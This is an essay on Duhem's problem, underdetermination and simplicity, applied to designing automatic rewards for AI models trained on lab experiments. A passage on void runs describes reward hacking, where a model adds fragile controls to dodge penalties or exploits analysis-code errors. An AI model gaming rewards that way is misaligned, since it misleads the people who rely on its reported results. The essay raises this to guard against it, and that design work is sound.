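In 1951 Quine extended holism to everything we believe. He thought of our beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. They could give up that belief, or they could decide that they are on the wrong street, that they were mistaken about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine thought even logic was open to revision. He noted a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true.

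The "Duhem-Quine thesis" combines two different claims. Duhem thought that a physicist tests a limited group of hypotheses together, while Quine thought that we test the whole of science. Gillies finds Quine's version implausible. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus used many assumptions, but not the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. In practice, then, anyone tracing an error has a finite list of assumptions to check. Gillies sides with Quine on logic and geometry, though. Duhem thought that common sense had established Euclid's geometry for good, but a few years later physicists accepted a theory of gravity based on a different geometry.

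Quine's claim is also stronger. Duhem held that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is false. Quine held that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that we change enough of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem never took this step, and in 1913 he declined to follow admirers who had carried his analysis into history and theology. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that the step does not follow from Duhem's position. That seems right, because if we keep $H$ and drop $A$, we still need a replacement for $A$ that, together with $H$, implies what we observed. We can always get one trivially by adding the observation itself as an assumption, but there may not be one worth believing.

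Quine knew that many of these revisions would be ridiculous, though critics such as Larry Laudan think he blurred the difference between what logic permits and what is reasonable. He thought people prefer to make few changes and to leave their most central beliefs alone, a preference he called conservatism and treated as a fact about our psychology. A program could perhaps apply it by giving each belief a weight and choosing the revision that changes beliefs with the lowest total weight. Someone would have to set the weights, but a more serious problem is that a conservative rule can be right in one case and wrong in another that looks just like it.

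### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early 1840s, Uranus, the most distant known planet, did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated for it. Their calculation combined Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity with auxiliary assumptions, including that only gravity acts on the planets, that the sun is far heavier than any of them, and that there are only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption about the number of planets. They calculated the mass and position an eighth planet would need to disturb Uranus as observed. In September 1846, astronomers found Neptune 52 arcminutes, or just under one degree, from the predicted position.

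Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the sun, was moving around the sun slightly faster than the theory allowed. Leverrier tried the same repair again. He proposed a planet between Mercury and the sun, called Vulcan, whose mass and orbit would account for the excess, but nobody could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 arcseconds per century, give or take 2.09. This time the fault was in the main theory, which Albert Einstein replaced in 1915 with general relativity. The new theory implies an excess of 42.89 arcseconds per century, which is within Newcomb's margin.

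Before anyone searched for the planets with a telescope, the two proposals looked equally good. Leverrier had calculated each planet's properties to fit the anomaly it was meant to explain. Each proposal protected a theory with an excellent record by changing one belief about what the solar system contains. A reward for restoring agreement with the data would have been the same for both, and applying a rule learned from the success with Uranus would have led to Vulcan. It took further observation to tell the proposals apart. A planet has consequences beyond the anomaly it was proposed to explain, and astronomers could look for it.

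Newton's theory was as false in 1846 as in 1915, but it was still right to blame the auxiliary assumption for the failure with Uranus. Finding which assumption caused a particular failure is therefore different from finding which assumptions are false. An experimental reward can at best help identify the assumption that caused each failure, one failure at a time.

### Duhem's appeal to good sense

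Duhem thought that scientists use "good sense" to choose how to revise a theory that has failed a test, so the choice is not arbitrary. He imagined two physicists in this position. One protects the theory's fundamental hypotheses by adding corrections and causes of error, and the other replaces a fundamental hypothesis. If both end up agreeing with the experiments, neither has logical grounds to criticize the other. But we may still judge, by good sense, that the first is defending a theory beyond repair, or that the second has discarded a sound theory to fix a detail.

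Duhem's example of good sense was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the projectile theory of light for years with one correction after another while Augustin Fresnel kept producing new experiments in favour of waves. Biot gave the theory up after Foucault's result. He could have kept it without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that would have been unreasonable. Gillies infers that an experiment can be crucial in practice if the scientific community, using its good sense, treats it as decisive.

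This may accurately describe how such disputes end, but it does not give a procedure for settling them. Duhem did not specify what good sense takes into account or how many corrections are too many. He admitted that its reasons are "vague and uncertain" and do not become clear to everyone at the same time, which is why the quarrels last so long. To improve good sense, he advised scientists to be impartial and not to let vanity make them lenient with their own theories, but a programmer could not implement this moral advice.

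Good sense is also unreliable. It would surely have seemed reasonable to blame an auxiliary assumption for an error as small as Mercury's. Duhem himself rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity. In 1915 he attacked relativity as an offence against common sense, although his own philosophy allowed for such a revision of Newton. Gillies suggests that Duhem saw the need for good sense because he lacked it. He agrees with Duhem that good sense is important, but thinks that philosophers still need to explain it and that it does not yet solve the problem.

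### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hope to do better with arithmetic. Suppose that $H$ has a prior probability of 0.9, that there is one auxiliary assumption $A$ with a prior of 0.6, and that the two are independent. An experiment then has an outcome $E$ that is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. There are four cases:

| Case | Prior probability | Probability of *E* | Product | Probability after *E* |
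|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* and *A* both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *H* true, *A* false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| *H* false, *A* true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.23, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. $H$ falls from 0.9 to 0.78, while $A$ falls from 0.6 to 0.13, so the failed prediction counts mostly against the auxiliary assumption. If we swap the priors but keep the same experiment and outcome, $H$ falls from 0.6 to 0.13 and $A$ only from 0.9 to 0.78.

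In this example, $E$ shows only that $H$ and $A$ are not both true, because $E$ is equally probable in the other three cases. In 2001, Michael Strevens based a general Bayesian treatment of auxiliary assumptions on isolating this part of the evidence's effect. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this idealization is much stronger than it looks. Real outcomes usually carry more information, which can change how the blame is divided between $H$ and $A$.

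Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained a slow speeding-up in the moon's motion, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was rational and not dogmatic. He starts from the same priors of 0.9 and 0.6, but observes that nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory had just as much trouble explaining the moon's motion. He therefore makes the outcome only one fiftieth as probable when $H$ is false and $A$ is true as when $A$ is false. The probability of Newton's theory, $H$, then falls only from 0.9 to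 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption, $A$, falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

With this extra information, the auxiliary assumption loses far more probability than Newton's theory even when their priors are exchanged. If Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. Dorling concludes that a failed prediction need not do most damage to the statement that was least probable beforehand, and that how well the alternatives explain the result matters more. He contrasts the moon case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain rising living standards, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory.

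Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave a similar analysis and took its agreement with history as a sign that the Bayesian model is essentially correct. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares this to a homework assignment in which the philosopher knows the verdict scientists reached and looks for probabilities that produce it. If we exchange all the numbers, not only the priors, the same theorem puts the blame on Newton's theory instead of the auxiliary assumption. She also doubts that the moon's motion justified near-certainty that the auxiliary assumption was false, given that the evidence about that assumption had been lukewarm. In her view, astronomers could at first say only that they had no right to blame Newton's theory, because nobody had ruled out an error in the auxiliary assumption. To blame tidal friction, they needed a severe test of that claim, which is roughly a test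 the claim would probably have failed if it were false.

Mayo seems right that the calculation does not solve Duhem's problem. The figure of one fiftieth, for example, is Dorling's estimate of how a typical astronomer of the time would have spread his confidence over the rivals to Newton's theory, including rivals nobody had thought of. Dorling does show that the verdict holds under large changes in the priors, and he identifies the judgements that matter most. A verifier could do this arithmetic instantly, but somebody has to supply the inputs, and saying where priors should come from is no easier than saying what good sense is.

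### When an experiment sets the reward

Gershman (2019), who studies how people use auxiliary hypotheses to protect their beliefs, calls the division of blame a "credit assignment problem". Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same term for working out which of a system's many choices led to its reward. A model that learns from experiments faces both problems at once.

Suppose a model proposes that a certain compound halves the activity of an enzyme, and writes a protocol to test this. A robot mixes the samples, an instrument measures them and a program analyses the readings. The model gets a reward of 1 if the measured activity falls by about half and 0 otherwise. If the measured activity does not fall, the reward is 0, but that result depends on the hypothesis, the protocol, the instrument and the analysis code together. GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so if other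 answers in the group succeeded, training makes both the hypothesis and the protocol less likely, whichever was at fault. When a test relies on many auxiliary assumptions, at least one often fails. If ten independent assumptions each hold 95 percent of the time, all ten hold only about 60 percent of the time, which is the prior that $A$ had in the example above.

Random failures of this kind mostly slow learning down, as a verifier's other random errors do. But an auxiliary assumption often fails for a particular kind of hypothesis. If the protocol dissolves everything in water, compounds that dissolve poorly will seem ineffective, and the model will learn to stop proposing them. An error can also make a hypothesis seem to succeed, as Laplace's did until someone checked his mathematics. If the analysis code contains such an error, the model will learn to propose hypotheses that benefit from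 it.

A reward based only on whether a prediction came true can also miss the most informative part of a result. Dorling describes a test of the theory that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect was out by a factor of two, so the prediction failed. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the theory, because an effect of roughly that kind would have been very surprising if the theory were false. Partial credit for near misses would help in this case, but someone has to decide how close a result must be to get credit, and that depends on what the rival theories predict.

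Scientists deal with these problems all the time, and much of what they do can be automated. The simplest remedy is to repeat the experiment. If a robot ruins one sample in five at random, a true hypothesis will fail three tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time. Repetition does not help if all three samples use the same spoiled batch of enzyme, so the laboratory also has to vary the auxiliaries, for instance by using a new batch, a different instrument or separately written code.

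Controls test the auxiliaries more directly. A positive control is a sample that should show the effect if everything is working, such as a compound already known to block the enzyme. In the first example, the failed prediction left $H$ at 0.78 and $A$ at 0.13. Suppose the control works 95 percent of the time if $A$ is true and 10 percent of the time if $A$ is false, whether or not $H$ is true. If the control works, $H$ falls to 0.37 and $A$ rises to 0.59, so much of the blame moves to the hypothesis. If the control fails, $H$ recovers to 0.89 and $A$ drops to about 0.01. The laboratory can measure both percentages by running the control many times with the equipment working and with parts of it deliberately broken. No comparable series of trials would give the prior of a new hypothesis.

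Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, points out that scientists often do solve Duhem's problem by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. Duhem was more pessimistic. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel. An automated laboratory is more like the watch, because someone can weigh what a pipette delivers, give the instrument a standard sample, and run the analysis code on invented data with a known answer. Simulations are even easier to take apart, but a simulator has scientific assumptions built into it. If a model proposes a true hypothesis that conflicts with one of those assumptions, the simulation can count against the hypothesis even when the code has no bugs.

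Each of these checks relies on its own auxiliary assumptions, such as that the control compound is correctly labelled or that the standard sample is uncontaminated. But this regress is less serious than it sounds, because different checks rely on different assumptions. If a laboratory tests its pipettes by weighing and its instrument with a standard sample, it would take a coincidence for all of these assumptions to fail in a way that makes a false hypothesis look true.

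A developer can build Mayo's advice into the reward by allowing a third verdict. If a control fails, the run is void, and the training algorithm leaves that answer out of the group instead of scoring it 0. The model then learns nothing from experiments that could not have tested its hypothesis. But this also allows a new form of reward hacking, because a void run is penalized less than a failure. A model that writes its own protocols could learn to include a fragile control whenever its hypothesis looks doubtful, much as Biot always had another correction ready. To reduce this risk, the developer could have someone else choose the controls before the experiment, and could accept a new excuse for a failed prediction only if it passes a separate test. The hypothesis that Neptune existed passed such a test, but the Vulcan hypothesis failed.

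## Rival theories supported by the same evidence

Even when the controls work, the instrument passes its checks and the model's prediction comes true, the result may support a rival hypothesis just as much as the one being tested. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination. A laboratory that could always trace a failed prediction to its source would still have this problem.

### Temporary and permanent ties

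The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates underdetermination with someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is transient, because more evidence, such as a look in the shopping bag, would show which combination they bought. Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence would show which theory is correct.

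Rival scientific theories often fit the available evidence equally well for a time. *Underdetermination in Science*, a survey chapter, gives the example of cholera. Before anyone had identified the bacterium responsible, the data did not settle whether the disease was contagious, came from breathing in decomposing matter or ran in families. In a more recent case, hungry chimpanzees beg from a trainer who is facing them rather than one who has turned away. They may understand that the trainer has to see them, or they may have learned that trainers who face them are more likely to feed them.

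A developer can hope to break a transient tie between two theories by collecting more evidence, but if the tie is permanent, no reward based on evidence will ever favour the true theory over its rival.

### Three causal graphs

Transient ties can survive any amount of data of the wrong kind. Suppose researchers have records of many patients, showing whether each one carries a certain gut bacterium (*X*), has inflammation (*Y*) and suffers from fatigue (*Z*). Three hypotheses about the causes are:

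- *X* → *Y* → *Z*: the bacterium causes inflammation, which causes fatigue.
- *X* ← *Y* → *Z*: inflammation lets the bacterium flourish and also causes fatigue.
- *X* ← *Y* ← *Z*: fatigue causes inflammation, which lets the bacterium flourish.

On all three, the bacterium and fatigue go together among patients as a whole, but are independent once we know whether a patient has inflammation. The agreement goes further than this. The three graphs correspond to three ways of calculating the probability of any combination of *x*, *y* and *z*:

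$$P(x)\,P(y|x)\,P(z|y) = P(y)\,P(x|y)\,P(z|y) = P(z)\,P(y|z)\,P(x|y)$$

The first two expressions are equal because $P(x)P(y|x)$ and $P(y)P(x|y)$ are both the probability of *x* and *y* together. The same step applied to *y* and *z* gives the third. So each graph can produce any pattern in the records that either of the others can.

For example, suppose that half the patients have each condition, and that *X* matches *Y* in 80 percent of patients, as does *Z*. Under every graph, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 percent of patients have all three conditions, and the graphs also agree on the percentages for the other seven combinations. Having ten million records instead of a thousand would make our estimates of these percentages more precise, but it would not help us tell which graph is true.

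An intervention, in which researchers change one variable themselves, can separate the graphs. The table gives the share of patients who would have the other two conditions after each intervention:

| Intervention | *X* → *Y* → *Z* | *X* ← *Y* → *Z* | *X* ← *Y* ← *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bacterium | inflammation 20%, fatigue 32% | inflammation 50%, fatigue 50% | inflammation 50%, fatigue 50% |
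| Remove the inflammation | bacterium 50%, fatigue 20% | bacterium 20%, fatigue 20% | bacterium 20%, fatigue 50% |
| Remove the fatigue | bacterium 50%, inflammation 50% | bacterium 50%, inflammation 50% | bacterium 32%, inflammation 20% |

Removing the inflammation gives a different result on each graph, so one trial of an anti-inflammatory drug could distinguish all three. Removing the bacterium would show only whether the first graph is true. The drug trial relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the drug doesn't also make people more alert, which would reduce fatigue whatever its cause.

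A reward for predicting held-out patient records would not distinguish between the three graphs, just as holding out more emeralds would not distinguish "green" from "grue". If the reward were for predicting the results of the drug trial, only a model that used the true graph would do well. If someone has listed the graphs, a program can work out from the table which experiment would be most informative.

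The patient records do rule out a fourth graph, *X* → *Y* ← *Z*, in which the bacterium and fatigue independently cause inflammation. If this graph were true, the bacterium and fatigue would be unrelated among patients as a whole. In the records, however, 68 percent of patients with the bacterium have fatigue, compared with 32 percent of those without it.

### Absolute velocity and hidden positions

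In 1980, Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known candidate for rival theories that no evidence could ever decide between. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. Suppose instead that the whole universe is moving through absolute space at a constant velocity $v$. Each body's position at time $t$ is then $x + vt$ instead of $x$. The distances between bodies stay the same, because all of them have moved by the same amount. Accelerations also stay the same, because $v$ is constant. Newton's law of gravity relates accelerations to distances, so it makes the same predictions for every value of $v$, and nobody inside the universe could find out which value is correct.

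This tie seems harmless. The philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that each rival adds a claim to Newton's theory, and that the theory itself implies we can have no evidence for that claim. We can drop it. If we believed in absolute rest and were wrong, nearly everything else we believed about motion and gravity could still be true. A verifier that rewarded all these theories equally would not miss anything important.

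In standard quantum mechanics, a particle usually has no definite position until someone measures it, whereas in David Bohm's 1952 theory it always has one, which measurement reveals. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, explains that the two theories assign the same probabilities to results in all ordinary circumstances but are not strictly equivalent. Bohm noted a possible difference, and compared its probability to that of a kettle freezing when placed on a fire. Norton observes that someone could once have used the same comparison to dismiss any test between classical thermodynamics and the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Physicists later found such tests in cases easier to study than kettles, so the tie between the two quantum theories might also be temporary.

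Cosmology has a stronger candidate. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that an observer could not tell apart even by living forever, because light from the regions that differ would never arrive. John Earman argues that a few cases like this should make us worry that there are more, and that we lack only the imagination to find them. Most philosophers of science are not convinced, because the good examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher asks for an actual rival before giving up confidence in a theory. That seems a reasonable reply to the claim that permanent ties are everywhere, but it does not help with the three causal graphs, where we already have the rivals.

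### Quine's thesis and changing evidence

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, proposed a general thesis about rival theories that no evidence could ever decide between. Two theories are empirically equivalent, in the usual sense, if they have the same observable consequences. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, formulates Quine's thesis as the claim that every scientific theory has an empirically equivalent rival that contradicts it and is not the same theory in different words. The last condition matters because it is easy to make a rival by rewording a theory. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new theory contradicts the old one sentence by sentence, although only the labels have changed.

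Quine called the underdetermination thesis "an open question" and meant it more narrowly than many readers assumed. He later explained, in a passage Bergström quotes in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, that he had conjectured underdetermination for our whole system of the world, not for every theory within it. Johannesson has since proved a version of the thesis for a large class of idealized theories that are consistent, have axioms a computer could list, and posit infinitely many unobservable things.

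But theories with the same observable consequences need not be equally believable. As Bergström points out, one might explain the data better, or fit better with other independently supported theories. Under Quine's stricter definition, two theories are empirically equivalent only if every observation counts equally for or against both. Johannesson's proof concerns what theories logically imply, so it does not show that his rivals are equivalent in this sense.

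In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the assumption that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. Their argument combines three familiar points:

1. What counts as observable changes as scientists develop new instruments.
2. Theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions.
3. The available auxiliary assumptions change, because scientists abandon some and discover others.

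Two theories with the same observable consequences may later have different ones, so any finding that they are equivalent is provisional. For example, the astronomical systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus could both accommodate the positions of the planets. Galileo then saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement does not allow. Theories that differed only over absolute velocity also seemed equivalent, but nineteenth-century physicists who thought that light travels through a stationary ether expected optical experiments to reveal the earth's motion through it. The experiments found no such motion, but the extra assumption about light had made absolute velocity something one could try to measure.

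Defenders of permanent underdetermination have two replies. They can include the auxiliary assumptions in the theories and compare whole systems, as Quine did. Or they can concede that new evidence can break a given tie between theories, which is what matters most for training, but insist that a new rival will always replace the old one.

Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must have equal support, because evidence can support a claim that does not predict it. One of their examples, which Singh (2022) covers in the seminar slides *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, is continental drift. The theory implies both that the climate of each region has changed and that old magnetic rocks are out of line with today's magnetic pole. Finding such rocks supports continental drift, and through it the claim about climate, even though that claim by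 itself implies nothing about magnetism.

A correct prediction can also fail to support a hypothesis. Suppose someone believes that reading scripture causes puberty, makes 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven, and finds nine years later that all of them have reached puberty. The prediction was correct, but the boys would have reached puberty without reading scripture. A reward for correct predictions would still give the hypothesis full credit. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on how probable the result would have been if the hypothesis were false, which requires comparing the hypothesis with its rivals.

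### One theory in two notations

Norton has a different objection to the thesis that every theory has equally supported rivals. Its defenders often generalize from a few pairs of equivalent theories. Norton argues that any pair simple enough to serve as an example may well be a single theory in two notations.

To prove in a journal article that two theories have the same observable consequences, we need a manageable description of those consequences. Normally we can describe them all only by using the theory's own central concepts. A short proof must therefore relate the concepts of one theory to those of the other, which is feasible only if the theories are very similar in structure. If we can translate each theory into the other without loss, they are probably the same theory, as with the two forms of quantum mechanics that physicists developed in the 1920s. If one theory has something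 extra, such as an absolute velocity, the other has the same observable consequences without it, so the extra part may well correspond to nothing in the world.

Philosophers have also tried to construct rivals by a general method. André Kukla proposed taking any theory *T* and forming the rival on which *T* is false but all of its observable consequences are true. Norton compares this to the claim that the world began in 4004 BC with the fossils already in place. Anyone who makes that claim relies on the geologists' account of the past to predict what we will dig up, but denies that any of it happened. The fossils are good evidence for the ancient past, but they are no evidence that the world began in 4004 BC rather than last week.

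Norton's argument is persuasive about theories that agree on all possible evidence. But a verifier only ever has some of the evidence, and theories that agree on that may be very different. The proof that the three causal graphs fit the same records took only a few lines, yet the graphs are different theories because they disagree about whether an anti-inflammatory drug would cure fatigue. A program that treated hypotheses as identical whenever they fit its data equally well would correctly merge two theories that differ only in exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule", but it would also merge the three graphs, which would be a mistake.

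### What is possible and what is reasonable

Some philosophers and sociologists concluded from underdetermination that evidence has little influence on what scientists believe. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that they confuse what logic permits with what is reasonable. He distinguishes three claims that often go under the same name:

| Claim | Laudan's view |
|---|---|
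| For any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories imply it. | True, but it shows only that we can't prove theories from evidence. |
| For any theory, at least one rival has equal support. | Possibly true, but nobody has established it. |
| Every theory has as much support as any of its rivals. | False. |

Laudan calls the last two the nonuniqueness thesis and the egalitarian thesis. If the egalitarian thesis were true, believing that the earth is flat would be as reasonable as believing that it is roughly round. He argues that the radical conclusions need this thesis, while the arguments support at most the weaker ones. In Goodman's riddle, for example, observing green emeralds may not settle whether all emeralds are green or grue, but it does show that not all emeralds are red. Likewise, the patient records were compatible with three graphs and ruled out a fourth.

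Laudan also distinguishes between a theory being logically compatible with the evidence, implying it, explaining it, and being supported by it. In his view, Quine's claim that we can hold on to any statement "come what may" conflates these relations. We can always make a theory compatible with an observation by deleting the auxiliary assumptions that led to the false prediction. But those assumptions normally helped to predict other things too, and without them the theory loses the support from those predictions. A theory also gains no support from implying the data if someone constructed it from the data for that purpose.

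Laudan uses an eighteenth-century dispute to show that evidence and rules can settle a choice between theories. Newton's theory implied that the earth bulges at the equator, while followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere or one stretched towards the poles. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure the earth's curvature, using methods that both sides accepted. Most of the scientists who assembled the evidence sympathized with the Cartesian side, but they agreed that the earth is wider at the equator. Laudan thinks they followed a rule like this: if two theories make conflicting predictions that we can test without presupposing either theory, we should accept the theory whose prediction is correct and reject the other. He claims only that this determined which of the two theories to prefer, not that it proved Newton right.

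A program could apply most of that rule, which is encouraging for automatic rewards. Someone would have to confirm that the measurements presuppose neither theory, but the program could then compare the two predictions with the result. Laudan's other standards are also fairly definite. He favours theories that are internally consistent, correctly predict surprising results and have passed tests on different kinds of phenomena. He thinks most writers on scientific method avoid relying on simplicity and fruitfulness because people apply those words so differently.

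The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Laudan cannot answer Quine by appealing to rules of good reasoning, because Quine holds that those rules are part of the web of belief and could be revised too. This may be a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify the rules from first principles. A developer needs only rules that scientists already accept, much as users of Lean need only axioms that mathematicians accept. But accepted rules may not be enough. The three causal graphs are all consistent, make the same predictions about patient records and have passed the same tests, so Laudan's standards favour none of them until somebody runs a trial.

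### The best of a bad lot

Laudan's defence of scientific method concerns choices among known rivals, and he explicitly does not require a theory to beat rivals nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill had already worried about such rivals, writing that besides two hypotheses that account for the known facts, "there are probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but which our minds are not equipped to conceive.

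Stanford argues that the history of science supports Mill's worry. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and today's. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Astronomers in 1800 had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity, but general relativity would have accounted for that evidence too. Stanford finds the same pattern in theories of inheritance. Each of these ties between theories is temporary, but new ones keep arising, and he concludes that our own best theories probably have rivals we haven't thought of.

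It is unclear how far this induction extends. *Underdetermination in Science* points out that new evidence has resolved many of the best-known historical cases, and questions whether we can assume that new ones will keep replacing them. Stanford accepts that history provides only fallible evidence, but his conclusion is more relevant to working scientists than Kukla's because it doesn't require exotic rivals produced by recipe.

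Van Fraassen used a similar point against inference to the best explanation. When we choose the best of the explanations we have considered, we may be choosing the best of a bad lot. To conclude that the chosen explanation is probably true, we need a reason to think that the true one was among those we considered. If a model writes eight hypotheses and the true one is among them only 30 percent of the time, even a perfect judge will pick it at most 30 percent of the time. Adding "none of these" would guarantee that the list contains a truth, but this option makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to compare with the others.

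The objection applies to rewards that only compare a model's own hypotheses. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for quality. GRPO gives the best answer an advantage of about +1.41. It would give the same advantage if the scores were 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, because the gaps between them are the same. Training therefore makes the best answer more likely even if all four are poor.

If the best answer in each group is slightly closer to the truth than the others, rewarding it will improve later groups, and the model may gradually reach the truth. However, a group of answers about Mercury's orbit might all propose the planet Vulcan, with different masses and distances from the sun. Comparing them could teach the model to calculate Vulcan's orbit more accurately, but we could not reward it for a new theory of gravity that none of the answers contained.

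A developer can reduce the problem by adding hypotheses from people or other models to the comparison, or by checking each answer against a fixed standard as well as against the other answers in its group. If even the best hypothesis misses the data by far more than the measurement error, the program can withhold the reward from the whole group. This check would catch a bad lot that fits the data badly, but it would not have caught Newton's theory in 1800, because that theory fitted the data very well.

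### How strong the thesis has to be

One premise of the argument against automatic rewards is that evidence alone does not fully rank hypotheses. The premise only requires that, on some of the tasks we want to train for, a model can propose at least two incompatible hypotheses that are equally supported by the evidence the verifier has when it assigns the reward. The causal graphs are an example, and medicine and biology contain many similar problems. The premise does not require permanent ties or Quine's thesis about systems of the world, let alone the egalitarian thesis. Laudan, Leplin and Norton could all accept it.

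But a premise this weak limits automatic rewards only slightly. If the tie is transient, a developer may be able to break it with an experiment, without scoring explanatory virtues. Until then, the verifier could give equal credit to each tied hypothesis, or it could reward the model for reporting the tie and naming an intervention that would break it, which would be the right answer for many scientific purposes.

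These options are less helpful when someone has to choose before the evidence arrives. A doctor may have to treat a patient before anyone has run the trial, and a laboratory that can pursue only one hypothesis needs some reason to pick it. To train a model to make such choices well, we need a reward that favours one of the tied hypotheses for reasons other than how well it fits the evidence.

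## Simplicity

When several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. This preference is called Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century theologian William of Ockham. People have quantified simplicity more often than any other explanatory virtue, which makes it the obvious candidate for an automatic reward, but they have measured it in many different ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* covers six kinds of measure and discusses whether simplicity is a single concept.

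### Three counts that disagree

The most common measures of simplicity count the entities that a hypothesis posits, its adjustable parameters, or the symbols needed to write it down. An adjustable parameter is a number that the hypothesis leaves open and that scientists set by fitting the data, such as the slope of a line. The three counts often rank hypotheses the same way, but they rank the explanations of Mercury's orbit differently. Leverrier explained Mercury's excess motion by adding a planet. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, with an exponent of about 2.00000016 instead of 2. Einstein replaced Newton's law with a new theory of gravity.

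| Explanation | New entities | New adjustable parameters | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverrier's Vulcan | One planet | Several (its mass and orbit) | A line of numbers |
| Hall's exponent | None | One | A few digits |
| General relativity | None | None | A new theory of space and time |

Leverrier's theory is the least simple if we count entities, and the other two tie. Einstein's is the simplest if we count parameters but the least simple if we count symbols. His central equation fits on a single line only because physicists have defined symbols that take pages to explain to someone who knows only Newton's.

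### Adjustable parameters

Counting parameters has the best statistical justification of the three. Real data contain random errors, or noise, and a hypothesis with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise as well as the pattern. It then predicts new data badly, because the noise will be different next time. The Akaike information criterion, from 1973, corrects for this by scoring each hypothesis as

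$$\ln L - k$$

where *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the hypothesis and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Higher is better. (Textbooks usually multiply by −2, so that lower is better.) The penalty is one unit per parameter for a reason. In large samples, an unnecessary parameter raises ln *L* on the old data by half a unit on average, by fitting noise, and lowers it on new data by another half.

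Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses. The hypothesis that it is fair has no adjustable parameters and scores −1.58. The hypothesis that it has some unknown bias has one parameter, which fits best at 0.6, and scores −1.38 − 1 = −2.38, so the fair-coin hypothesis scores higher. With 8 heads, the fair-coin hypothesis scores −3.12, which is lower than the unknown-bias hypothesis's −2.20.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) that data can help us choose which form of curve to fit, because Akaike's result provides a way to estimate how accurately each form will predict. Many philosophers had assumed that data cannot guide this choice, and that it must rest on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. If Forster and Sober are right, a verifier can penalize extra parameters without anyone assuming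 that nature is simple.

However, a theory can predict accurately without being true. Suppose we know that a coin lands heads at least 51 percent of the time. If the true figure is 51 percent, an estimate from 10 tosses will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, whereas the false hypothesis that the coin is fair is off by one. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, points out more generally that simple models can predict better even when we know in advance that the truth is complex. He adds that such models can badly mispredict the effects of an intervention, because intervening may change the pattern in the data.

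The criterion cannot break some ties, such as the one between the three causal graphs for fatigue. Each graph has five adjustable probabilities, one for the first condition in the chain of calculation and two for each of the others. All three fit any set of patient records equally well, so they always get the same score. They also posit the same entities.

The number of parameters also doesn't always reflect how flexible a hypothesis is. A straight line has two parameters, while the curve *y* = sin(*bx*) has only one. Yet for almost any choice of *x* values, we can find a large *b* that brings the curve as close as we like to any heights between −1 and 1. The curve can therefore fit nearly any data in that range, including pure noise.

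### Bayesian model comparison

Bayesians can penalize flexibility without counting parameters. They compare hypotheses by how probable each made the data before anyone had fitted anything. If the coin is fair, the probability of 6 heads in 10 tosses is

$$\binom{10}{6}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{210}{1024} \approx 0.205$$

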